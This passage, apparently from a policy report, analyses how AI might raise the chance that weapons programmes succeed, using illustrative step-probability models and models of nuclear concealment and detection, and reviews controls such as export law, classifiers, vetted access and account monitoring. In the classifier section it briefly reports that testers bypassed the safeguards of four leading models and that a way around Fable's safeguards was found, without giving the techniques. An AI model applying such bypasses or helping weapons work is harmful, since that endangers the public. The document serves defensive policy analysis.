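Coordination by an AI agent might especially help people who have only some of the expertise they need. Bajema and Zarka report that, for biological weapons, much of the uplift from AI goes to people with intermediate expertise, such as scientists who know their own field but not how to turn its products into a weapon. An agent could cover the fields they lack and keep the parts of the project consistent. It might also let them work with fewer people, which would reduce both the communication needed and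 the number of people who might reveal the project. A team of ten contains 45 pairs of people who may need to keep each other informed, compared with six pairs in a team of four. However, an agent that runs on a company's service leaves a detailed record of the project there.

A fair test would compare three groups of teams on a long, harmless project, such as building a small automated brewery. One group would have no AI, another would have a model that answers individual questions, and the third would have the same model set up to plan the work, record decisions and assign tasks. If teams in the third group finished more often than those in the second, coordination would have helped beyond what answering questions did. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, and nobody seems to have published one.

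Coordination also calls for a different kind of control. A developer would have to look at the project as a whole, because each request may seem harmless on its own. Even then, the developer may see only part of the project. In one of Anthropic's virus cases, the operators of a research platform sent some of their users' requests to other companies' models.

Programme coordination would qualify as a pathway if agents could do it, but the published cases don't show that they can. People chose the goals in Yemen and dealt with the failed launch. The agent that built the circuit board worked without help for less than three hours, with everything it needed within reach of the arm. For now, agents are better described as a link between the existing pathways. That description would no longer be adequate if an agent could keep a project going for months, through late deliveries and failed tests,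 for a user who didn't understand the plan.

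## How much does help on one step change the chance of a finished weapon?

A weapons maker needs every part of a project to work, but an AI model may help with only some of them. The effect on the whole is easiest to see in an unnamed project with five steps, all of which must succeed. If p1 to p5 are the chances of success at each step, the chance of finishing is:

P = p1 × p2 × p3 × p4 × p5

Suppose the chances of success at five steps are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. These numbers are invented and don't describe any weapon. Their product is 0.003, so about three such projects in a thousand would finish.

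| What changes | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.003 |
| The first step becomes certain | 0.006 |
| One of the 0.2 steps becomes certain | 0.015 |
| Every step becomes 1.4 times as likely to work | 0.016 |
| The group gets five tries at every step | 0.35 |
| Five tries, each 1.4 times as likely to work | 0.60 |

Perfect help with the first step only doubles the chance of finishing, because that step already worked half the time. Perfect help with one of the steps that had a 0.2 chance of success multiplies the chance of finishing by five. A modest 1.4-fold gain on each of the five steps does slightly better, multiplying it by about 5.4. The 1.4 comes from Hong and colleagues' uncertain estimate for a typical laboratory task, and there seems to be no comparable figure for the other steps of a weapons programme.

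### Trying again

Most projects allow more than one attempt at a step. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a step with a 0.2 chance of success per attempt, five attempts raise the chance to 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67. Five attempts at every step raise the chance of finishing from 0.3% to 35%, far more than the assumed AI help achieves on its own.

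If AI then makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to work, the chance of finishing rises from 35% to 60%. The ratio is smaller than without retries (1.7 instead of 5.4), but the increase is much larger (25 percentage points instead of 1.3). A claim that AI "multiplies the risk by five" therefore means little unless we know how many attempts the group can make.

Violent groups often can't risk many attempts. In a July 2026 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian argue that testing and development expose a group to surveillance and infiltration, according to Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026). Suppose each attempt at a step has a 20% chance of success and a 10% chance that the police discover the project and end it. Five attempts then give a 55% chance of success, compared with 67% if there were no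 risk of discovery. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance is no more than two in three.

AI could matter most where a failed attempt is dangerous. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, who described using AI to study failed attacks, among other things. A former commander said that trial and error can kill, whereas AI gives accuracy. The article argues that small gains like this can add up to a new capability, which is consistent with how gains on every step multiply. However, the interviews record what former members believe helped them and don't measure how much p changed.

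### Where the arithmetic can mislead

The formula is exact only if each number is the chance of success given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Researchers usually measure steps separately, but people who do well at one step tend to do well at others, as in the Active Site trial. If one group in five can do both of the 0.2 steps and the other four can do neither, the chance of passing both is 0.2 instead of 0.04, which raises P from 0.003 to 0.015 without any help from AI.

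Repeated attempts may not be independent either. A brewer with a faulty thermometer will spoil the fifth batch for the same reason as the first, so five attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. A brewer who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. Good troubleshooting advice helps brewers learn from their failures, which raises p from one attempt to the next, but p is fixed in the formula.

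The list of steps can also be wrong. A group might skip a step by buying a finished component or settling for a cruder weapon. If there are two independent ways to get past a step, each with a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 0.36. But planners also overlook steps, and three forgotten steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, would cut P to an eighth of its original value.

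AI won't help equally with every step. It may save weeks on software but do nothing for someone who can't obtain a material. A step that already works 80% of the time can't become 1.4 times as likely to work, because that would exceed 100%. Bad advice can also lower the chance of success.

P also covers only part of the danger. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the attempt rate, the success rate and the severity of an attack. If 100 groups try and each has a 0.003 chance, the expected number of finished weapons is 0.3. If AI persuades 1,000 groups to try but helps none of them, the number is 3. The paper concludes that more wars outside the great powers would probably raise expected harm, mainly through the success rate, though this is least certain for biological attacks. According to the paper, coordination by AI could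 plausibly increase all three factors, but its estimates for this are given with low confidence.

No one can put a probability on an event nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. A step model covers the first two groups at best. The paper proposes having one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. This would move some events out of the unimagined group, but the underwriters would still have few observations to check their estimates against.

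### What the experts in the VCDNP survey thought

Because most steps lack measurements, Bajema and Zarka surveyed specialists as part of a year-long study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The survey had about 150 questions covering each stage from research to delivery, as well as operational planning and disinformation. Respondents answered some questions with a rating on a scale and could give written comments on others. They came mostly from the United States and allied countries, and answered only the sections that matched their expertise. Most core questions received 20 to 42 answers on nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 on biological weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons.

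The overall verdict was that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". Respondents thought it could speed up or improve many stages, but that a lack of practical skill, organisation or access to good data would still hold people back.

Opinions differed by weapon and by type of AI. Most of the nuclear specialists agreed that predictive AI could help with simulation and numerical codes if it had good data, but they thought generative AI would help only modestly. For biological weapons, a majority saw value in predictive tools trained on genetic sequences, though many added that experiments would remain a major hurdle. The chemical specialists agreed strongly that AI could help predict toxicity but rejected the idea that it could automate most stages of production.

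The published summary reports these views as "most respondents" or "strong consensus" and gives no percentages, so a reader can't tell whether 55% or 95% agreed. It also isn't fully consistent about scaling up production. One passage says that biologists regarded AI and automation as a major help, especially for well-resourced groups, and another says that AI has limited impact. The second statement comes from the workshop that followed the survey, so the two may reflect different people and different questions.

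The survey's greatest weakness now is its age. Bajema and Zarka published it in September 2025, before the 2026 models existed and before the results of the Active Site trial came out. Respondents who doubted that AI could produce useful designs, for example, had not seen a model meet every listed requirement on 12 design tasks. They may still be right about the physical steps, where there is much less sign of progress.

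Some later assessments reach similar conclusions. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, by Byman and Subrahmanian, expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be cumulative rather than revolutionary. It notes that firearms, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade, and that groups have little reason to replace methods that work. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy at West Point, likewise argues that terrorists prefer cheap and reliable technology, and that many of the anticipated threats are still hypothetical.

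These are good reasons to expect few attempts at unusual weapons. They are weaker evidence about P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, because a group that has never tried to build something reveals little about whether it could.

### Novices, experts and the people in between

AI can be "an accelerator, not an equaliser" even if it raises everyone's chance of success at each step by the same proportion. Suppose a project requires five steps to succeed, and a skilled team has an 80% chance at each step while a novice has 20%. The team finishes 33% of the time and the novice 0.03%. If AI multiplies the chance of success at each step by 1.2, the team's chance of finishing rises to 82% and the novice's to 0.08%. Both are about 2.5 times as likely to finish as before, but the skilled team accounts for almost all of the increase in finished projects.

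If AI instead acted as an equaliser, raising the chance of success on every step to at least 0.5 but adding nothing above that, the skilled team would gain nothing. The novice's chance of finishing a weapon would rise about a hundredfold, but only to 3%.

Models seemed to narrow the gap between less and more skilled people on the written biology questions that Zhang and colleagues set, but much less so in the Active Site trial. The effect on a project that combines written and physical work would probably fall somewhere in between, limited by the project's physical steps.

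The largest relative gains may go to people whose expertise falls between that of novices and all-round experts. Suppose a group has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of four steps but only a 10% chance at the fifth, because nobody in it has the right background. Its chance of finishing is about 4%. If AI raises the chance at the weak step to 50%, the chance of finishing rises to about 20%. This fits Bajema and Zarka's finding about people with intermediate expertise in biology, and they say much the same about people with some background in chemistry.

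Developers' thresholds don't describe this group very well. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers people with basic technical backgrounds. Its CB-2 threshold, for novel weapons, now requires a model to replace top specialists throughout the project. A model that raised the group's chance of success on one weak step from 0.1 to 0.5 would make a finished weapon five times as likely, yet it might fall well short of CB-2. It might not meet CB-1 either, if people with only basic training remained stuck on the other four steps.

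Homeland Security Newswire quotes Anthropic's red team as finding that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that previously took "scarce, highly-trained human experts". Models can match experts on several tasks without crossing CB-2, because a programme needs the other tasks done too. But for a team that lacked only those experts, help with one task might be enough.

### The step that holds everything else up

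The chance of a finished weapon cannot exceed the chance of completing the least likely step. If one step has a 1% chance of success and AI makes all the others certain, the project still fails 99 times in 100. Engineers call this step the binding constraint, and it differs by weapon.

| Programme | Binding constraint | Where AI seems to help most | What a failed attempt costs |
|---|---|---|---|
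| Nuclear | Obtaining and processing fissile material | Simulation, component design, running an existing plant | Scarce material, years of work and a risk of discovery |
| Biological | Making living organisms behave predictably outside a computer | Early research and written plans | Time and samples, with results that may not repeat |
| Chemical | Obtaining enough material and handling it safely | Literature search and planning | Possible injury, and materials that authorities monitor |
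| Missile | Making all the parts work together in flight | Flight software and simulation | Usually the whole vehicle |

For nuclear weapons, Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI doesn't significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a programme, though they think it could help a state that already has a plant to improve the plant's yield. A newcomer could gain more from AI in design than an established nuclear power, whose scientists optimised their designs decades ago. This is a partial exception to the "accelerator" verdict, although the newcomer still needs fissile material.

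Biological programmes require much less industry, but this doesn't necessarily make P higher, because a plan that works on paper can fail when an organism changes or dies, and repeating a procedure doesn't always repeat the result. AI's strength in early research therefore improves the chances of steps that probably weren't the least likely to succeed. This could change if models became as helpful in the laboratory as they are in written tests.

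AI could help someone plan a chemical programme, but Bajema and Zarka point out that it would not remove the danger of handling toxic products. An accident can end a small programme by injuring the only person who knows how to run it.

The VCDNP study covers missiles only as a means of delivery, so there is no comparable expert survey for missiles themselves. Software is a larger part of a guided missile than of a chemical weapon, so a language model could help with more of the work. But the group in Yemen used Claude for guided-missile software, and the group's only known test appears to have failed.

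If AI removed the hardest step in one of these programmes, the next hardest would become the main constraint, and help with it that had seemed useless would start to matter. A model's contribution to P therefore can't be judged once and for all from its performance on a single step.

### Hiding a nuclear programme and finding one

Producing fissile material is the limiting step in a nuclear programme and also the easiest to detect. The plants are often large and can leave traces in the environment, whereas a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory. Monitoring has therefore concentrated on the material. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) ask what happens if AI improves concealment faster than detection.

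Their model gives each side a score. Enabling technologies, such as AI, simulation software and 3D printing, start at 20. Detection technologies, such as satellites and inspection tools, start at 50. The proliferator's lead is the enabling score minus the detection score, so it begins at −30. The chance that the world discovers a secret programme depends on that lead:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × lead))

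The 0.1 is a floor, because even a very well-hidden programme might come to light through luck or a defector. With the scores level, the chance is 55%. If the proliferator is ten points ahead it falls to about 12%, and if the detectors are ten points ahead it is 98%. (An earlier equation in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make programmes easier to find as concealment improved.)

The model then adds up the undetected attempts over ten years:

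R = the sum over time of (attempts per year × the chance of escaping detection)

Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 attempts a year, or one every 20 years. R is an expected number of attempts, so it can exceed 1, although the paper first introduces it as a probability. The probability of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R).

Enabling technologies grow along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. Their early growth rate is equivalent to doubling every three years in Limited AI, the slowest scenario, every 25 months in Disruptive AI and every seven months in Transformative AI. Detection improves in jumps, because governments usually pay for upgrades after a crisis. The usual path adds 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven, while a "moonshot" adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six and also makes detection more sensitive to the gap.

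These choices produce six scenarios. Allison and Herzog also run each one with opportunism, in which more states start secret programmes once they see that detection has fallen far behind. This can raise the rate of attempts to as much as four times the original. The table gives R over ten years.

| Growth of enabling technology | Usual detection | Moonshot | Usual, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
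|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An R of 1.44 means a 76% chance of at least one undetected attempt in the decade, compared with 16% for an R of 0.17. The moonshot removes almost all the risk in the slowest scenario and almost none in the fastest, unless opportunism is included. Allison and Herzog conclude that detection alone is enough if AI progress is moderate, but not if it is very rapid.

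Both halves of that conclusion depend on the scale of the scores. The moonshot raises detection to 82 at most, while the enabling score can reach 120, so it always overtakes detection if AI advances fast enough. The sensitivity tests only try ceilings from 100 to 140, so they don't cover the case where physical limits keep the enabling score below 82. In the Limited AI scenario, the paper says detectors stay ahead for the whole decade. But on the same curve the enabling score would pass 82 after about 10.3 years, so the moonshot postpones much of the risk until just after the modelled decade ends.

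The starting point is also optimistic about detection. Allison and Herzog chose the steepness of the detection formula to match the roughly 90% detection that international inspectors aim for, yet at the initial gap of 30 points the formula gives a detection chance above 99.99%. The history they cite includes Iraq's large secret programme, most of which inspectors missed before 1991.

The figure of 0.05 attempts a year is based partly on a count of secret programmes discovered since 1991, excluding two that began before then. The count misses any programmes that stayed hidden. If only half of all programmes were discovered, the true rate would be twice as high and every figure in the table would double.

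Allison and Herzog varied six assumptions one at a time and found that the strength of opportunism had the greatest effect on R. They report that increasing it from its lowest to its highest value more than doubled R on all three growth paths. That can't be right for Limited AI, where their results with and without opportunism are practically identical. Their results for the detection floor are also inconsistent. In the main text, they say that raising the floor from 0.10 to 0.15 halves R in the fastest scenarios, but in the appendix, they report that lowering it from 0.25 to 0.05 increases R by about a quarter. The formula supports the appendix. Because R is proportional to one minus the floor, raising the floor from 0.10 to 0.15 reduces R by less than 6%.

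Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem rather than a forecast, and it works reasonably well for that. It shows that the timing of detection upgrades can matter more than their size. It can't show which growth rate is realistic. The seven-month figure matches one estimate of AI's progress on software tasks, but doing longer software tasks isn't the same as making a nuclear plant easier to hide.

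Montgomery suggests that states may struggle to use the technology well, as they did with earlier equipment. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who know how to use it, much as Ukraine's hobby drone racers became the core of its military drone operations. Their reply is convincing for software skills but less so for producing fissile material, because using a chatbot every day doesn't teach anyone to run an enrichment plant.

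An undetected attempt can still fail for technical reasons. The nuclear model leaves out that chance, which is what P measures, while the five-step model mostly leaves out detection. If the fastest scenario produced 0.4 undetected attempts and a quarter of them succeeded, the expected number of new secret arsenals would be 0.1. A full count of new arsenals would also include some detected attempts, because discovery doesn't necessarily stop a programme, as North Korea demonstrated.

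### Predictions that events could test

A forecast that events can prove wrong is more useful than an invented probability. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), published in October by Harvard's Belfer Center, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack involving AI may occur. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote it, discussed the work in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

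The paper counts an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Casper said these limits resemble those in some laws on advanced AI. It is easy to check whether an event meets them, but harder to check whether it was "AI-enabled", because investigators would need to know what the attackers could have done without a model. Anthropic's weapons cases lack the same comparison. Casper mentioned an attack in India in which people had consulted models about poisons such as ricin, but that doesn't establish that the models made any difference.

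Casper expects the model involved to be either an open-weight one, which anyone can download, or a closed one with poor safeguards. He would be wrong if an attack relied on a well-protected closed model. But people may call any safeguards poor once an attacker has got past them, so a fair test requires someone to grade each model's safeguards in advance.

His expectations about timing vary in precision. He said something would happen "eventually", which is impossible to refute, and also spoke of credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already. He was much more specific about computer attacks. He said open-weight models tend to trail closed ones by about six months, so he expected an open-weight model with the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Testers can check that prediction because it includes a date and a named level of ability.

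He offered nothing as precise for biological and chemical attacks. He said there is less open research on them and there have been no major incidents so far. A single successful attack would not help much in estimating P without some idea of how many groups had tried and failed.

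## Which controls can work on which pathway?

Weapons makers mostly ask questions that students, engineers and doctors ask too, so almost any control on AI models also hinders honest people. Stewart therefore wanted restrictions to depend on the kind of help. He would leave general explanations mostly unrestricted, since the facts are probably public, but he made it a key priority to stop models from getting weapons parts made. Blocking knowledge can even hinder work against proliferation. Stewart noted that models often won't help nonproliferation researchers analyse texts about weapons.

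### Is the argument from proportion still right?

Whether a restriction is proportionate depends largely on how many of the people it affects mean harm. Suppose a brewing website wants to block people who plan to distil spirits illegally, and its filter catches 95% of them but also blocks 1% of everyone else. If the site filters every question about fermentation, and one person in 100,000 asking them is an illegal distiller, a million questions lead it to block nine or ten distillers and about 10,000 other people. If it filters only questions about building a still, and one person in 100 asking them is an illegal distiller, 10,000 questions lead it to block 95 distillers and 99 other people. The second approach wrongly blocks far fewer people for each distiller it catches, with the same filter, because honest people ask about building a still much less often than they ask about fermentation.

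Evidence since 2024 weakens Stewart's case for not restricting knowledge. In the written tests by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models did several times better than novices with only the web, so withholding explanations would hinder a weapons maker more than Stewart assumed. However, much of that advantage did not carry over to the laboratory in the Active Site trial. Withholding general chemistry or biology would also now affect hundreds of millions of users. Together, these points favour withholding a narrow set of answers about steps specific to weapons.

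His argument for restricting manufacture is strong for physical objects, but it doesn't apply to flight software like that of the group in Yemen, because nobody has to order software from a factory. Purchasing requests can also look innocent, as they did in the Moscow procurement case, and a model that refused them all would be useless to any purchasing department.

| Control | Pathways it acts on | What it misses | Cost to legitimate users |
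|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Mainly troubleshooting and engineering design | Published information, and users who hide their identity | Licences and delay, or loss of access for foreigners |
| Refusals and classifiers | Knowledge retrieval, troubleshooting, engineering design | Requests that look harmless, and downloaded models | Wrongly refused questions |
| Vetted access | The same three, for advanced work | Qualified people with bad intentions | Paperwork, and exclusion of people without a known employer |
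| Account monitoring and reporting | All four, on a company's own service | Work done offline or spread over several services | Less privacy, and some false suspicion |
| Screening of orders and customers | Production | Software, and goods with many ordinary uses | Questions and delay, especially for new customers |
| Blocking software in 3D printers | Production on private machines | Machines without the software, and unfamiliar designs | Refused prints of harmless parts |

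### How export law divides information

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods or information abroad, or to particular people. The two main sets of US rules are the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items, and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items. Most of these rules predate chatbots, but they already treat the pathways differently.

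Export controls mostly exempt knowledge retrieval. The ITAR control "technical data", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines as information required for activities such as designing, producing, testing or repairing defence articles. The definition excludes information in the public domain and general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. Under the Code's *§ 734.7 Published*, the EAR similarly exclude information that has been made available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution, for instance in a library or on an open website. A model can therefore explain why thin metal vibrates under a cutter without releasing anything that needs a licence.

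For engineering design, the ITAR definition specifically includes blueprints, drawings, plans and instructions. A drawing of a missile bracket might need a licence even though a drawing of a similar shelf bracket does not.

Troubleshooting comes closest to a "defense service" under the ITAR. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.32 Defense service* covers giving foreign persons, in the United States or abroad, assistance or training in the design, testing, repair or use of defence articles. An engineer who explains a failed test to a foreign rocket team could therefore need a licence even if they share no drawings. Unlike the definition of technical data, the definition of a defense service has no exception for general principles, so advice based on a textbook might still count.

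A related Commerce rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, bars Americans and American companies from supporting chemical or biological weapons work anywhere in the world without a licence, and nuclear or missile work in many countries. Support includes any service that the provider knows may assist such work. An AI company that doesn't know what a customer is building probably doesn't break this rule, but keeping the account open could become an offence once its investigators work out that the customer is building a missile. The EAR also treat wilful avoidance of the facts as knowledge, so deliberately not investigating may not protect the company.

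The exclusion for published information does not cover files that are ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool and will produce a firearm or its frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. These files stay controlled even when anyone can find them online. This rule is close to Stewart's idea of proportion because it leaves explanations free but controls machine-ready instructions. The distinction was easier to justify when it took a skilled person to turn a drawing into machine instructions, but AI agents can now do much of that conversion.

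### Does a model's answer count as an export?

Both sets of rules define controlled information by what it is for, regardless of who or what produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* (December 2025) concludes that a model's answer can therefore be subject to export controls. Its authors' organisation, the Law Reform Institute, had tested models from four American developers with help from a specialist who used to classify items for the State Department. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get round safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of military item.

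The result depends on expert judgement, and outsiders can't check it because the institute didn't disclose the categories. Nobody built anything to find out whether the answers were right. Accuracy may matter legally as well as practically, since it's hard to see how a made-up dimension could be "required" for producing a weapon.

Models learn largely from public material, which is an obvious defence, but Just Security argues that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no publication contains. This is plausible, but someone would have to decide how much combining turns public facts into new technical data. The article also points out that an answer to one user isn't a publication. That matters only if the content is new, because a private answer that repeats a library book still contains public information.

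The company that runs the model would probably be the exporter, since the foreign user is the recipient. Civil liability is strict, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model. To comply, it would have to classify each answer in seconds, although a specialist can spend hours on one. It would also need to know who the user was and where. The same answer might require no licence for a Canadian in Canada but be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. For a South African in the United States, it might count as a "deemed export", a release of controlled information to a foreigner inside the country.

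AI companies can comply with export controls more easily for their own staff than for the public, because they know their employees' nationalities. Universities and defence contractors already use technology control plans, which combine access logs, personnel screening and training. For the public, a company could refuse every question that touches a controlled field, but those fields include much of aerospace and advanced manufacturing. The Just Security article recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexibility elsewhere. It also recommends that regulators consider whether foreign models would give the same answers.

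Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that export controls meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. This could happen in AI safety testing, where a company may need a licence before a foreign colleague can read a model's export-controlled answer and judge how dangerous it is.

Any broad rule on model outputs would probably be challenged in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) finds that the US Constitution significantly limits how the government can regulate AI, and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech may give some protection to what models produce.

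### The government's actions in 2026

The closest thing to a practical test began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

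The government was more worried about cyberattacks than physical weapons. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found what the government considered a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and other public models had similar weaknesses. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether.

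Commerce had often sent such letters about chip exports, but *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter relied partly on a provision about military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to foreigners from every country. It also treated use of a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions from between 2009 and 2014 that took the opposite view of cloud software. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought Commerce lacked that power.

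An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog suggests that the exclusion for published software offered Anthropic a plausible defence. The defence might have failed because customers could use the models but not obtain copies. One customer, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The withdrawal of the letter left the main legal questions open.

The letter was a very blunt way to control weapons knowledge. It did not distinguish between a request for a missile part and a request for a spreadsheet, and Fable's users, including Americans, lost access for more than two weeks.

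In November, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a much more detailed rule on a different subject, remote access to advanced chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. BIS gives the development of more effective weapons as one reason. The official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also covers chips and servers. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes, so the rule is a change of policy.

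The same rule removed an earlier control on model weights, the parameters set during training, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS had never enforced that control. So by the end of 2026, the United States had specific export rules for AI chips, but only general definitions covered models' answers. Neither department appears to have published guidance on how those definitions apply to answers.

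### Classifiers

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and can add a separate classifier that checks the conversation. Stewart described OpenAI's early version, in which ChatGPT would begin an answer and then delete it when the classifier flagged the text. He saw technical weaknesses in having to collect examples of harmful text in advance and in the likelihood that most examples would be in English and other widely spoken languages.

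Developers can now generate many of the examples. In 2025, Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear weapons questions with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear stockpile. The agency supplied a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones, and Anthropic tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial conversations. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

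That is a good result, but artificial conversations are more clear-cut than real ones. A test could also produce no false alarms in 100 harmless conversations even if the true false-alarm rate were about 3%. Anthropic found false alarms in actual use when events in the Middle East led people to discuss news about nuclear weapons. Reviewing several flagged conversations together showed that these were harmless.

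Classifiers are unusually well suited to detecting requests for help with nuclear weapons. Few people have an innocent need for detailed weapon designs, so a developer can block requests for them without refusing many ordinary questions. Biology is harder because a method that helps to make a weapon may also help to make a vaccine. Engineering is harder still when a part's use can't be inferred from its shape, as with the rippled bracket.

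Determined users can also get past safeguards. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, used well-known techniques to bypass the safeguards of four leading models. Developers can respond by making the classifier stricter, but it will then usually refuse more honest users as well.

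### Checking the user

A classifier that sees only the question can't distinguish a virologist from a beginner who types the same thing. Stewart suggested letting certain groups bypass the classifier after a careful review of their organisation and their need, an approach known as vetted access. It makes strict classifiers less disruptive, because the people most likely to be refused for no good reason can apply for an exemption.

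The exemption works best for people who are easy to vouch for. A university can confirm that a professor works there, but an independent researcher or a two-person company may have nobody to vouch for them. Export rules could also exclude some applicants by nationality, as Stewart foresaw. Who should make the decisions is also disputed. When the government was approving users of advanced models in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers", according to the Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

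Vetting checks credentials much better than intentions. It should stop most novices, but a scientist in a state weapons programme has a real degree and laboratory, and may not know what the programme is for. All five of Anthropic's biological cases involved working scientists. Vetted users therefore still need some monitoring after they get access.

In account monitoring, investigators look for patterns in an account's requests over days or months. A series of questions about guidance, warheads and a failed launch is much stronger evidence of weapons work than a single question about flight software. Monitoring is the only control on the AI company's side that can cover all four pathways, because investigators can see how requests fit together. But it is slow, and the Yemeni group had already built tools that worked offline before Anthropic banned it.

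A ban closes one account, but the user can take the project to another company unless someone passes on a warning. After the June dispute, Anthropic agreed to tell the US government about any malicious activity, according to a Hindustan Times description of a letter from the commerce secretary. That commitment covers only Anthropic, and OpenAI reported none of the users it suspended over poisons and biological weapons.

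A general duty to report would need a threshold. If companies reported every alarming question, the police would receive reports about novelists, worried parents and people testing the chatbot. A threshold limited to definite plans would miss people who never state a purpose. A workable rule might require a report when a user states an intention to harm someone, or when a trained investigator concludes that a weapons project is under way. Honest users would still lose some privacy, because someone has to read the flagged conversations.

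### What open-weight models put out of reach

All these checks depend on a company running the model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer has no account that a company could monitor or close. Stewart observed that developers of open models weren't supplying classifiers, and that a user could leave one out. Developers can't recall copies after release, so their main opportunity to act comes before it, when they can test the model and keep hazardous documents out of the training data.

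Casper, discussing computer attacks, estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months. If so, safeguards on a closed model give DNA suppliers and others that long to prepare. The lag may be longer in fields where good training data is scarce.

Open-weight models are also gaining users. A Lawfare commentary reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of all AI users, and the models they use run on servers owned by other companies, which could monitor requests if they chose to or the law required it. The 61% therefore shows how far use has moved beyond American developers, but it doesn't measure how many people run models privately.

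Export law may even favour open release, which is harder to control. Model weights posted online for anyone to download and share probably count as published, and so are exempt from the EAR. But a company that keeps its weights private and answers questions through a service with safeguards may be responsible for each answer that contains controlled information.

November's chip rule wouldn't fill this gap because it targets large amounts of computing power for companies in particular countries, while a small group needs only enough to run one model.

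### Checks on orders and machines

A parts service can screen an order regardless of whether a person, a closed model or an open-weight model wrote it. Screening involves checking the item and the customer, and the value of each check depends on what the company sells.

DNA suppliers can learn a lot from the sequence a customer orders. Many compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and have a specialist examine close matches. They also check that the customer has a plausible reason for the order. Comparison is less reliable for newly designed sequences, so suppliers will increasingly need to predict what a sequence does. Most of the burden of screening falls on honest researchers who work on dangerous diseases, because their orders are the ones that match.

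A machining service can learn less from the item ordered, since a metal part can have many uses. It has to rely more on who the customer is and whether the order makes sense for that customer. A brewery doesn't need to explain an order for tank fittings, but the service should call a newly formed company that orders precision parts and won't say what they are for. These calls take time, and small firms without a trading history will get more of them.

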